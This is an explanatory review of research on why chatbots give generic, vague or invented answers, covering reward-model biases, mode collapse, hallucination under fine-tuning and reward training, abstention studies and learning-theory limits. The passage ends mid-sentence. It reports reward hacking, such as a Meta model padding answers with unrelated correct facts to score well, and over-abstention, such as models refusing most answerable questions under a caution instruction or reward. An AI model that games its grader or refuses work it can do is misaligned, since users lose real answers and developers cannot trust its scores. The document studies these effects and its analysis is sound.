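Generic text from modern chatbots is more often a smooth paragraph than a stock phrase, partly because of post-training. In a common method, human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters favour a kind of wording for reasons unrelated to quality, the chatbot can learn to produce it.

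Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether raters favour typical text, meaning text to which a pretrained model gives a high probability. They expected so because psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar, and to judge a statement truer when it is easy to take in. They modelled the score an answer receives as

score = true usefulness + α × log probability of the text + noise

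so that a positive α means typical wording earns extra credit. To hold quality steady, they used a dataset in which people had rated each answer separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 when the base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did, with a standard error of 0.07 in each case. As an answer's lead in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above, its predicted chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

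That is a substantial effect, but some of it may reflect answer quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more typical. A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* gave weaker evidence. Across four datasets, five pretrained models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6 to 61.7% of pairs, where chance is 50%. This test didn't control for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets.

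Typical text isn't always generic. For the model that read Varnholt's obituary, "She was born on 3 May 1951" may be both the most typical answer and the most specific. According to the theory in *Verbalized Sampling*, typicality mainly decides between equally good answers, so the bias toward typical text should matter most for open-ended requests. It leads to generic text when the most familiar acceptable answer is also the least informative.

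### What reward models overvalue

Reward models score some features of answers more highly than human raters do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features, including length, jargon and vagueness, defined as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and used a language model to write two versions of an answer, one with the feature exaggerated. Both versions were rewrites, so that side effects of rewriting would not bias the comparison. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same 80,000 human and machine preferences.

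The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, and the vaguer answer about 61% of the time. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Three chatbots used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favoured vague answers more than people did.

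One question asked how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. People preferred the more specific of two answers, but the reward models scored the vague one higher. The specific answer named the types of model involved and what they could be trained to do. The vague one listed headings such as "Objective and Significance" and "Ongoing Challenges", each followed by a remark that could apply to almost any research topic.

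Some of the reward models' apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists. In the example, the vague answer was a bulleted list and the specific one was prose, and in a separate test the reward models chose the version with more list formatting 89.5% of the time. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also found strong preferences for lists, bold text and emojis in reward models, GPT-4 and human evaluators. The vagueness test used only questions about language research, which the researchers chose because they call for detailed answers.

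The training data is part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4% of the time. Reward models can turn a slight tendency like this into a strong one, or learn a preference that people don't have. In constructed pairs of answers, for example, extra length correlated at −0.09 with people's choices and 0.67 with the reward models' choices.

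Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced reward models' bias towards vague answers by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer was deliberately vague, wordy or full of jargon. This cut how often the models chose the vaguer answer from about 61% to 38.5%, and lowered their score on a general test of reward models by about 0.9%. The experiment tested only the reward models, so it doesn't show how much vaguer a chatbot becomes when developers train it on their scores. The paper also cites earlier work that reported the opposite bias, towards concrete answers, which could encourage fabrication where the concrete details have no support.

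### Hedging to avoid a penalty

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that training data favours vague answers because they are harder to prove wrong, so raters penalise them less. They didn't test this, but arithmetic shows how a model could learn to hedge. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, as in the earlier example, an unsure guess at Varnholt's birth year loses points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. The sentence about her curiosity also scores zero if the grader finds no error in it. If the grader gives it even a tenth of a point for sounding helpful, it scores highest of the three. A penalty for errors therefore trains a model to abstain only if the grader also scores empty text below an honest "I don't know".

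Penalties for harmful answers could have the same effect. Suppose raters mark down specific advice about combining two medicines whenever it might be dangerous, but never mark down "It's best to speak to your doctor". Recommending a doctor is then the safe choice for every medical question, including those the model could answer well. Unlike "Probably in the 1950s", which depends on the conference programme, a hedge learned this way appears regardless of what information the model has.

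### Saying little and saying the same thing

Generic output is easy to confuse with mode collapse, in which a model produces only a narrow part of the range of valid answers. One can test for generic output by changing the question and checking whether the answer changes, and for mode collapse by repeating the same question and comparing the answers. The table shows that either can occur without the other.

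| | Much the same answer on every run | A different answer on every run |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the question | Varnholt's correct birth date, from the model that read her obituary | A new invented birth date each time |
| Would fit many questions | The sentence about her curiosity, each time | A new platitude about her character each time |

In the top-left cell, a user wants repetition. It is a fault only when a question has many good answers. *Verbalized Sampling* gives the example of a chatbot that was asked five times for a joke about coffee and replied each time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. The joke is specific to coffee, so the fault is repetition.

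*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of such repetition. The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended requests that real users had sent to GPT-4 and selected 100 of them. In the main analysis, 25 models answered each request 50 times with random decoding. The researchers converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 meaning identical. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

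Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a description of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page. The researchers also asked for a metaphor about time and reported that the 1,250 answers formed just two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

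Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed both the clusters and the baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They collected 9,000 new metaphors on 12 topics from 15 models and re-examined answers from 43 of the original models. The two clusters had appeared in a two-dimensional view of the embeddings, but in the new data such a view captured only 25 to 41% of the variation. Three clustering methods applied to the full embeddings all found more than two groups.

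The researchers also had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label what each answer compared time to. In the new data, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver, with some answers offering several metaphors. In the original data, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the answers were still highly concentrated. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so it is a favourable example for the original claim.

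The objection to the baseline matters more for the general result. Two answers to unrelated requests share no subject, vocabulary or format, so almost any two answers to the same request will look similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that used clearly different ideas, such as describing time as a river or as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 under a decoding method meant to increase variety. Their percentage is still two to three times as high, though this ratio is rough because the two figures come from different sets of models.

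Some repetition therefore remains after the stricter comparison. Newer models also repeat themselves. In the new data, answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805. Neither study shows whether models repeat themselves more than people would, because neither has a baseline of human answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of human writers might often do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants, but didn't use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

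The two groups also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to address repetition in training, because changing the decoding method left most of it in place. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that different prompts can reduce it. When the researchers asked for unexpected imagery, or told the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the share it couldn't classify roughly doubled, the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't check whether quality suffered. In *Verbalized Sampling*, asking for five answers with a probability for each made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by a similar embedding measure, and human judges also rated the results as more varied. This suggests that much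 of the variety from pretraining survives in the finished chatbot, though ordinary requests seldom bring it out.

Post-training methods differ in how much variety they remove from a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers can leave the output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset. It also cites evidence that training on human preferences narrows the output.

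## What decides whether a model that lacks the answer invents or goes vague?

Whether a model invents a birth date for Varnholt or writes vaguely about her curiosity depends partly on its fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which developers train it further on chosen questions and answers. Some of those questions concern things the model never learned in pretraining. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that these unfamiliar examples affect how the model later responds to other questions it can't answer.

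### The blind guess

Suppose developers fine-tune the conference-programme model on a thousand questions about when obscure scientists were born, each with the correct date. The model can't connect these names to their dates, but it can still reduce its training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the example answers, by learning to answer such questions with a plausible date. It then does the same when a user asks about Varnholt.

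Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess". It is the one distribution of answers that best fits all the unfamiliar examples if the model ignores the questions:

P_unf = the P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. P is a probability distribution over answers, sᵢ is the training signal for example i (a target answer or a reward), and L is the loss.

The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, using multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and short trivia questions from TriviaQA. They counted a TriviaQA question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model got it wrong in more than 6 of 12 attempts.

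For MMLU, they fine-tuned two versions of the model. In the first version's training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while in the second's, half were B and half were C. Both versions favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first version drifted towards 25% for each letter and the second towards 50% each for B and C. By splitting its probability between B and C, the second version gets a loss of 1 bit per unfamiliar training example, compared with 2 bits if it spread its probability evenly over all four letters. This lowers the loss without helping the model answer any particular question.

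On TriviaQA, a version trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A version trained to answer the unfamiliar examples with "I don't know" increasingly gave that reply instead. A third version was trained with just as many "I don't know" replies, but on randomly chosen questions, and it abstained equally often whether or not it had the answer. Examples of abstention therefore help only if they match the questions that model can't answer, so a dataset that suits one model may not suit another.

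By the same logic, a model fine-tuned on pleasant generalities as answers to obscure questions should drift towards giving them. Kang and colleagues didn't test this, but the formula isn't specific to dates or abstentions.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported a simpler version of the effect in image and text classifiers. Across eight datasets, as inputs became less like the training data, for example through the rotation of handwritten digits, the predictions moved towards a constant. This was roughly the best prediction a network could make for the whole training set without using the input, which for a classifier is how often each label occurs. Unusual inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants dominated the output. There were exceptions, including images designed to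 cause errors. In a fine-tuned language model, the default reflects the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples rather than all the training data.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the harm from training on unknown facts to the model forgetting facts it used to know. This explanation is compatible with Kang and colleagues' account, since a forgotten fact becomes an unfamiliar one, and the blind guess then predicts what the model will answer. They acknowledge that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones, such as Varnholt's birth date for the conference-programme model.

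### Rewards for guessing, abstaining and going vague

When developers train with rewards, the blind guess is whichever response earns the most on average across unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. In one version abstaining also earned −3, and in the other it earned 0. An answer with probability p of being right earns, on average,

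2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time and earns −1.75 on average, so the model should guess when abstaining earns −3 and abstain when abstaining earns 0. It did so on both MMLU and TriviaQA. A blind guess at a trivia question is almost never right and earns close to −3 on average, but that is still no worse than abstaining when abstaining earns −3. When abstaining earns 0, the model should answer only if it is more than 60% sure.

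Before this training, the researchers had taught the model to abstain on 50% of MMLU questions and 40% of TriviaQA questions, so the rewards only had to strengthen one of two existing behaviours, answering or abstaining. The version that penalised abstention resembles the benchmark grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise, where "I don't know" scores no better than a mistake.

Later work confirms that the reward for abstaining has a strong effect, and shows that it can make models abstain too often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. In *KARL* (2026), a reward that only distinguished right from wrong eliminated abstention, while some training runs that rewarded abstention quickly reached 100% abstention. In *To Answer or to Abstain*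 (2026), which studied models that search the web, adding unanswerable questions to the training led one model to refuse 52.2% of the time, while others that had first learned from example answers kept answering anyway.

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, a biography can be vague. For longer text, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for each correct fact, −3 for each wrong one and nothing for an omitted one. To see how such a reward affects vagueness, suppose that the conference-programme model is 90% sure Varnholt was born in the 1950s, and that the grader accepts any true claim as a fact. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) notes that researchers often instruct human and AI judges to prefer more specific answers, so the last two columns of the table add a hypothetical bonus for each bit of information in the claim, whether or not the claim is true.

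| Answer | Chance of being right | Average reward, no bonus | Bonus of 0.2 per bit | Bonus of 0.5 per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented exact date | Below 0.1% | −3.00 | 0.03 | 4.58 |
| A guessed year | 12% | −2.40 | −1.07 | 0.92 |
| "In the 1950s" | 90% | 1.50 | 2.16 | 3.16 |
| "I don't know" | No claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The sentence about her curiosity | 99% | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

With no bonus for detail, the generic sentence scores highest because it is the least likely to be wrong. The coarse answer overtakes it at a bonus of about 0.14 points per bit, and the invented date overtakes both at about 0.38. So the same model, with the same knowledge, would learn to be vague, informative or dishonestly precise depending on how much the grader rewards detail. A bonus for true claims only would not reward the invented date. A fact-checker that ignored the generic sentence because it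 contains nothing to check would score it 0, and the coarse answer would then score highest even without a bonus.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model exploited this kind of reward in early experiments at Meta. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored highly for both accuracy and detail. To prevent this, the researchers added a reward for answers that a language model judged better than a reference model's answer to the same question.

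Kang and colleagues' own results were closer to the coarse answer than the generic one. Checking every fact during training was too slow, so they trained reward models to estimate the score, but these also guessed when they lacked the knowledge to judge a claim. The training data for one reward model came from GPT-3.5 and included many correct facts that the model couldn't verify, and it overrated unfamiliar claims. Another was trained on Llama 2 7B's own answers, where unfamiliar claims were mostly marked wrong, and it did not overrate them. The table gives the average share of true facts in the finished models' answers.

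| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 47% | 45% |
| Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reward model trained on Llama 2 7B's own answers | 64% | 80% |

The model in the last row gave at least as many true facts as the one trained on example answers, and far fewer false ones. For *Sam and Friends*, an old television puppet show, the model trained on example answers invented a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The other model wrote only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets, which is less detailed but mostly right.

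Kang and colleagues also describe getting this result from example answers alone. If the examples leave out details the model doesn't know, its answers become shorter and contain fewer errors. They used rewards in their experiments instead because rewriting long answers is expensive. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested the idea more directly. Adding unfamiliar material to the training answers made the model less truthful, while removing it made the model more truthful but less helpful. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) points out that this method uses a model's uncertainty to estimate what it knows, and that the two may be only weakly related.

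### From repetition to invention

A model can only invent a convincing answer if it writes well enough. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) studied what weaker and stronger models do when they run out of facts. The researchers wrote 95 questions with at most 15 answers each and prompted models to list 25. One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", but the rings have only five. Pythia-12B, an open model, almost always gave correct answers first, then made-up ones, and then repeated itself.

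Small Pythia models mostly repeated earlier answers, while larger ones invented more. Longer training had the same effect. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, Pythia-6.9B mainly repeated itself, and later it produced both more correct answers and more inventions. Ivgi and colleagues place "degenerate text" between repetition and invention. This text follows a repetitive pattern without copying exactly, such as a list of nearly identical web addresses. Instruction-tuned models also tended to repeat less and invent more. Llama 3 70B was an exception, because its instruction-tuned version often stopped early or changed the subject. That version gave fewer facts of every kind, but the share it invented didn't fall.

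The researchers put made-up names into 100 questions so that none had a correct answer. For example, they asked for 25 manga by the nonexistent Haru Tanemura. None of the models abstained. Invented answers accounted for about 15% of the output of Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% for larger ones, which repeated themselves less.

The prompt itself encouraged this. It gave a heading for a list of 25 manga and then the number 1, which a model that only predicts text would naturally follow with a title. But on the real questions, the trend held even when the prompt no longer specified 25 answers. Average repetitions fell from 16.4 in smaller Pythia models to 9.7 in larger ones, while inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Nearly all the instruction-tuned models invented more when told to list only facts they were sure of.

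Random decoding shifted the balance the same way. At higher temperatures, Pythia-12B repeated itself less, invented more and gave fewer correct answers. Once a model runs out of facts, its most probable next item may be one it has already listed. A random draw is more likely to produce a new item, which will usually be wrong. It can also skip a correct answer that greedy decoding would have chosen.

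### Is degenerate text the same as bland prose?

This ordering might suggest that vagueness is a weakness that better models outgrow. But degenerate text is not the same thing as a chat assistant's bland prose. Ivgi and colleagues measure degeneration by dividing the number of different tokens in a text by its total length. Wikipedia passages typically score 0.7 to 0.8, while the weaker models' biographies fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens. Here is the same measure for two 18-word passages, counting words instead of tokens:

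| Passage | Different words | Score | What the reader learns about her birth date |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Varnholt was born in 1951. Varnholt was born in May 1951. Varnholt was born on 3 May 1951." | 8 | 0.44 | The exact date |
| "Her early years gave her a lasting curiosity about the natural world. Colleagues admired both patience and rigour." | 17 | 0.94 | Nothing |

Degenerate text repeats itself within one answer, whereas generic output could be given as the answer to many different questions. Random decoding breaks up this repetition, but it doesn't correct a reward model that scores vague answers too highly.

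Inventing an answer and going vague may still share a cause, since both let a model continue fluently without the missing fact. No study seems to have tested this directly. Ivgi and colleagues sorted facts into correct, repeated and invented, so a true platitude would either count as correct or drop out of the analysis. They found that stronger models invent facts where weaker ones repeat themselves, but their results don't show how often either kind goes vague.

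### Larger and better-instructed models

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks included adding long numbers, solving anagrams and naming the largest city within a given distance of another. The researchers sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, and calculated

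incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect)

The score is the share of a model's failures that are wrong answers rather than avoided questions. Suppose one model fails on 60 questions out of 100, avoiding 40 and getting 20 wrong. Its score is 33%. Another fails on only 40 but gets 38 of them wrong, so its score is 95%. The second model is correct more often, but it also gives nearly twice as many wrong answers.

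The score rose as models grew, and models fine-tuned to follow instructions avoided answering far less often than models that were only pretrained. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4. Models also did not reliably avoid harder questions more often than easier ones, as they should have if avoidance depended on their ability to answer correctly.

The avoidance that disappeared was rarely an "I don't know". Pretrained models mostly produced text that nobody could read as an answer, much like the failures of the smaller Pythia models. Fine-tuned models admitted ignorance more often when they avoided a question, but not consistently or often enough to offset the overall decline in avoidance. Zhou and colleagues also counted hedging and evasion as avoidance, so their figures don't separate abstention from generic output. They later published dozens of examples in which newer models, including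 o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still tried to answer questions beyond their ability. They describe these examples as anecdotal, so the examples don't show how common the problem was.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg when the user hasn't stated its weight. Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often. The researchers also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Training on example answers and human preferences mostly increased appropriate abstention, but reduced it on questions that left out necessary context.

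The disagreement probably comes from the questions. Zhou and colleagues asked questions that had answers, some of them too hard for the model, whereas many AbstentionBench questions have a visible flaw. Kirichenko and colleagues also counted caveats and partial answers as abstention. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) shows the effect of a visible flaw. Its five models answered 98.3% of complete factual questions, and 39.1% of those answers were wrong. When the researchers removed the thing a question referred to, the models asked for clarification 33.7% of the time. On ordinary factual questions, then, models still almost never avoid answering, as Zhou and colleagues reported.

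An instruction can change this default. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, told models to answer only when sure and otherwise say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then abstained on more than 80% of questions, so the researchers dropped the instruction for those two. A similar instruction made the older models in *From Loops to Oops* invent more.

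### What reasoning training changes

Developers train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, partly by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", which again favours guessing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable mathematics problems fell from 30% before training to 8% afterwards.

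Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The model refused 85% of unanswerable mathematics problems. Its accuracy on a set of answerable school problems was 85%, compared with 90% under the ordinary training. It also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, instead of 9%. But the factual test contained no answerable questions, so it does not rule out that the model also began refusing questions it could answer. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, needed a larger share of unanswerable problems before it learned to refuse.

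Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. The reasoning models often made up the missing information, and their written reasoning sometimes included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain.

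*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) separated the effect of reasoning from that of reward training by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice with the same data and rewards, once with a written reasoning step and once without. The model's use of invented tools rose sharply with the reasoning step and only moderately without it.

Longer reasoning can also make a trained model more or less likely to answer, without adding to its knowledge. Zhao and colleagues varied how long 14 reasoning models thought about factual questions, with no access to outside sources. For most of them, longer thinking didn't consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave more wrong answers when it thought longer, and on one benchmark 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers with longer thinking, but 93.1% of the errors it avoided became abstentions rather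 than correct answers. A model's confidence in a guess can also grow as it reasons. In one case, gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" while inventing supporting details.

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training must have this effect. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on example answers and then with rewards can reduce hallucination, while either stage alone tends to increase it. It also cites a study in which reward training often increased hallucination even after training on examples. The choice of reward may matter more than the reasoning itself, since *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models got better at abstaining when they were rewarded for reasoning efficiently.

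## Does reducing fabrication make answers less informative?

A model can avoid fabrication by saying almost nothing. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives the example of a model whose only output is "I am a language model", which is true whatever the user asks but almost never useful. Real models trained to fabricate less lose less information than this. In experiments, they lose some right answers along with many wrong ones, though a less specific answer can often keep part of the information. Theorists have proved that a model that learns only from valid examples must usually either make errors or lose part of its range.

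### Learning from valid examples alone

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes text generation as a game. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, which could stand for all the true statements about some subject. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list given to the generator. The list can be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The adversary reveals the language's strings one at a time, in any order, and eventually reveals them all. After each one, the generator must output a string that the adversary hasn't revealed, and it gets no feedback on whether that string belongs to the language. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, every string it outputs belongs to the language.

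Whole numbers can stand in for strings. Suppose the list contains the set of all whole numbers, including the negative ones, and every set of the form "all whole numbers from n upwards", where n is any whole number. The adversary has revealed 3, −5, 0 and 12. The language might start at −5, start at −40 or have no start at all. The revealed numbers fit each of these possibilities, but 13 belongs to every set on the list that contains them. A generator that always adds one to the largest number revealed so far never makes a mistake.

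Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a successful strategy exists for every numbered list of languages. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines the strategy. The generator keeps a chain of languages that fit all the strings so far, each contained in the previous one, and outputs a string from the smallest it has reached. Eventually the true language joins the chain, and all later languages in the chain are subsets of it, so the output is valid. Before that point, the generator may draw on a language that is too large and make errors, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare to hallucination. Afterwards, it may draw on a thinner and thinner part of the true language, which they compare to mode collapse.

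Earlier work left open whether a generator could avoid producing invalid strings without losing the ability to produce some valid ones. Kalavasis and colleagues made the question precise with two definitions. A generator is consistent if the chance that it can output anything invalid falls to zero as its training examples increase. It has breadth if the chance that it can output every valid string it hasn't seen rises to one. With enough examples, a generator with both properties can very likely produce every valid unseen string and nothing invalid.

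Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this is impossible for any list whose languages can't be identified from valid examples, which includes most lists of interest. Their proof covers every generator that writes one token at a time, as language models do. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) then presented a list for which no generator of any kind has both properties.

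The argument starts from a much older result by Mark Gold, who studied programs that must name the language instead of adding to it. In the number game, the adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the program answers "all numbers from 0 upwards". The program must eventually give this answer because it may be the right one. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the program answers "all numbers from −1 upwards", then reveals −2, and so on. Repeating this forever reveals every whole number, so the right answer is "all whole numbers", but the program never settles on it.

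Now suppose that a generator had both consistency and breadth. After enough examples, the numbers it had seen and the numbers it could output would together match the true language exactly. A program could then name the language by checking which numbers the generator can output. It would go through the list in order and pick the first language that agrees with the generator on 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, checking more numbers as time passes. Each wrong language ahead of the true one differs from it somewhere, so the program would eventually reject it and settle on the right answer. Gold showed that no program can do this, so the generator can't exist. (Kalavasis and colleagues also prove the result for random training examples, which takes more work.)

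Invalid examples remove the obstacle. If −5 is in the language and −6 is labeled invalid, the language must start at −5. For any numbered list of candidate languages, a program can pick the first one that fits all the labels so far. Every wrong language ahead of the true one will eventually conflict with a label, so the program will settle on the true language, and a generator can then produce all of it.

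Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, because the feedback includes examples of bad answers as well as good ones. But the labels in Gold's setting are always correct and eventually cover every string, whereas human preferences cover few answers and contain mistakes. Research on mode collapse found that human preferences can also narrow a model's output.

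### Do more errors buy more range?

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a less strict standard than full breadth, the share of the true language that the generator outputs over the whole game. On numbered lists, a generator can always reach a share of one half while making only finitely many errors. No generator can guarantee more, because it can't repeat what the adversary has already revealed, which may be the other half. So a generator can eventually stop making errors without restricting itself to a small part of the language.

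Panigrahi and colleagues then studied lists too large to number, and allowed errors to continue indefinitely at a limited rate. In one of their constructions, strings come in groups of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and once the adversary has revealed one string from a group, the rest of the group is safe to output. The generator can therefore fail only when the adversary reveals the last string in a group. After 10,000 steps the adversary can have finished at most 140 groups, for an error rate of at most 1.4%. After a million steps the rate is at most 0.14%. The rate keeps falling towards zero, but every generator makes infinitely many errors on that list in the worst case.

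Panigrahi and colleagues show that accepting more errors doesn't always let a generator cover more of the language. For any error rate above zero and any share of the language up to one half, they construct a list on which a generator can achieve both values but can't improve either one, however much it sacrifices the other. They leave open whether there are lists on which accepting more errors does increase coverage.

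### Why a narrow model can still be specific

Breadth concerns the set of strings a model can produce, whereas a generic answer is a single string that tells the reader little. A model that could only output "Edda Varnholt was born on 3 May 1951" would have almost no breadth, but its answer would give an exact date. A model that could produce every true sentence would have full breadth but might still answer a question about her birth date with the sentence about her curiosity. Both sentences count as valid strings, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between them.

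Kalavasis and colleagues note that most of their results extend to prompts. Breadth would then mean being able to give every valid reply, but a user who asks for a birth date needs only one. The theorem is more relevant to the repetition measured in *Artificial Hivemind* than to vagueness, and it doesn't show that an assistant must be vague.

If the strings are facts, a consistent generator without breadth is less informative in one respect, because it can't produce some of the true ones and a user who asks for one of those won't get it. But the proof doesn't show which facts are lost or whether anyone would want them. It also describes what happens as the number of examples grows without limit, so it can't be used to predict how much a particular model loses, which has to be measured.

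### Removing doubtful claims

In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write biographies at a requested level of accuracy, a task they call Factuality-Controlled Generation. Mistral-7B, a small open model, first wrote biographies of 500 people. GPT-4 split each biography into atomic claims, and the researchers measured Mistral's confidence in each claim as its probability of calling the claim true. They removed claims one by one, starting with those Mistral was least confident in, until the share supported by Wikipedia reached a target. GPT-4 then joined the remaining claims into a paragraph. The researchers repeated this for targets from 10% to 100% and trained Mistral on the results.

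The table gives the percentage of new biographies, from a test set of 183 people, that reached each target.

| Method | At least 80% of claims correct | At least 90% | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about accuracy | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Instruction only | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Instruction and training | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

Without training, asking the model for accuracy didn't help. With training, almost a quarter of the biographies were entirely correct when the researchers asked for 100% accuracy. When they asked for 80%, the gain was about five biographies, which could be chance. A user who wanted 80% would have done better to ask for 100%, since a fully correct biography meets both targets.

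At similar accuracy, the trained model's biographies also contained somewhat more claims than those from the instruction alone. Gong and colleagues conclude that training improves the trade-off between factuality and informativeness. Their introduction defines informativeness as the number of supported claims relative to length, but their method section counts all atomic claims, "whether correct or not". A wrong birth date therefore counts as much as the right one, and "Varnholt was a scientist", "Varnholt studied water" and "Varnholt had colleagues" together count three times as much as her exact birth date.

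Counting claims can show that an answer has become shorter, but not that it has become generic. This limitation matters for any method that deletes doubtful claims, because the claims a model assigns the highest confidence tend to be the least specific.

### Rewarding the most informative correct answer

In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) examined the opposite problem, that models often give less specific answers than they could. A model may answer that Barack Obama was born in the United States when it could have named Honolulu, or even the hospital. The researchers assembled 3,000 questions, each with correct answers ranked from most to least informative. For questions with several answers, such as which awards someone has won, a fuller list ranked higher.

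They trained models in two stages. If a model's answer was right but not the most informative, they trained it on an answer one level higher, and if it was wrong, they trained it on "I don't know". They then used these rewards:

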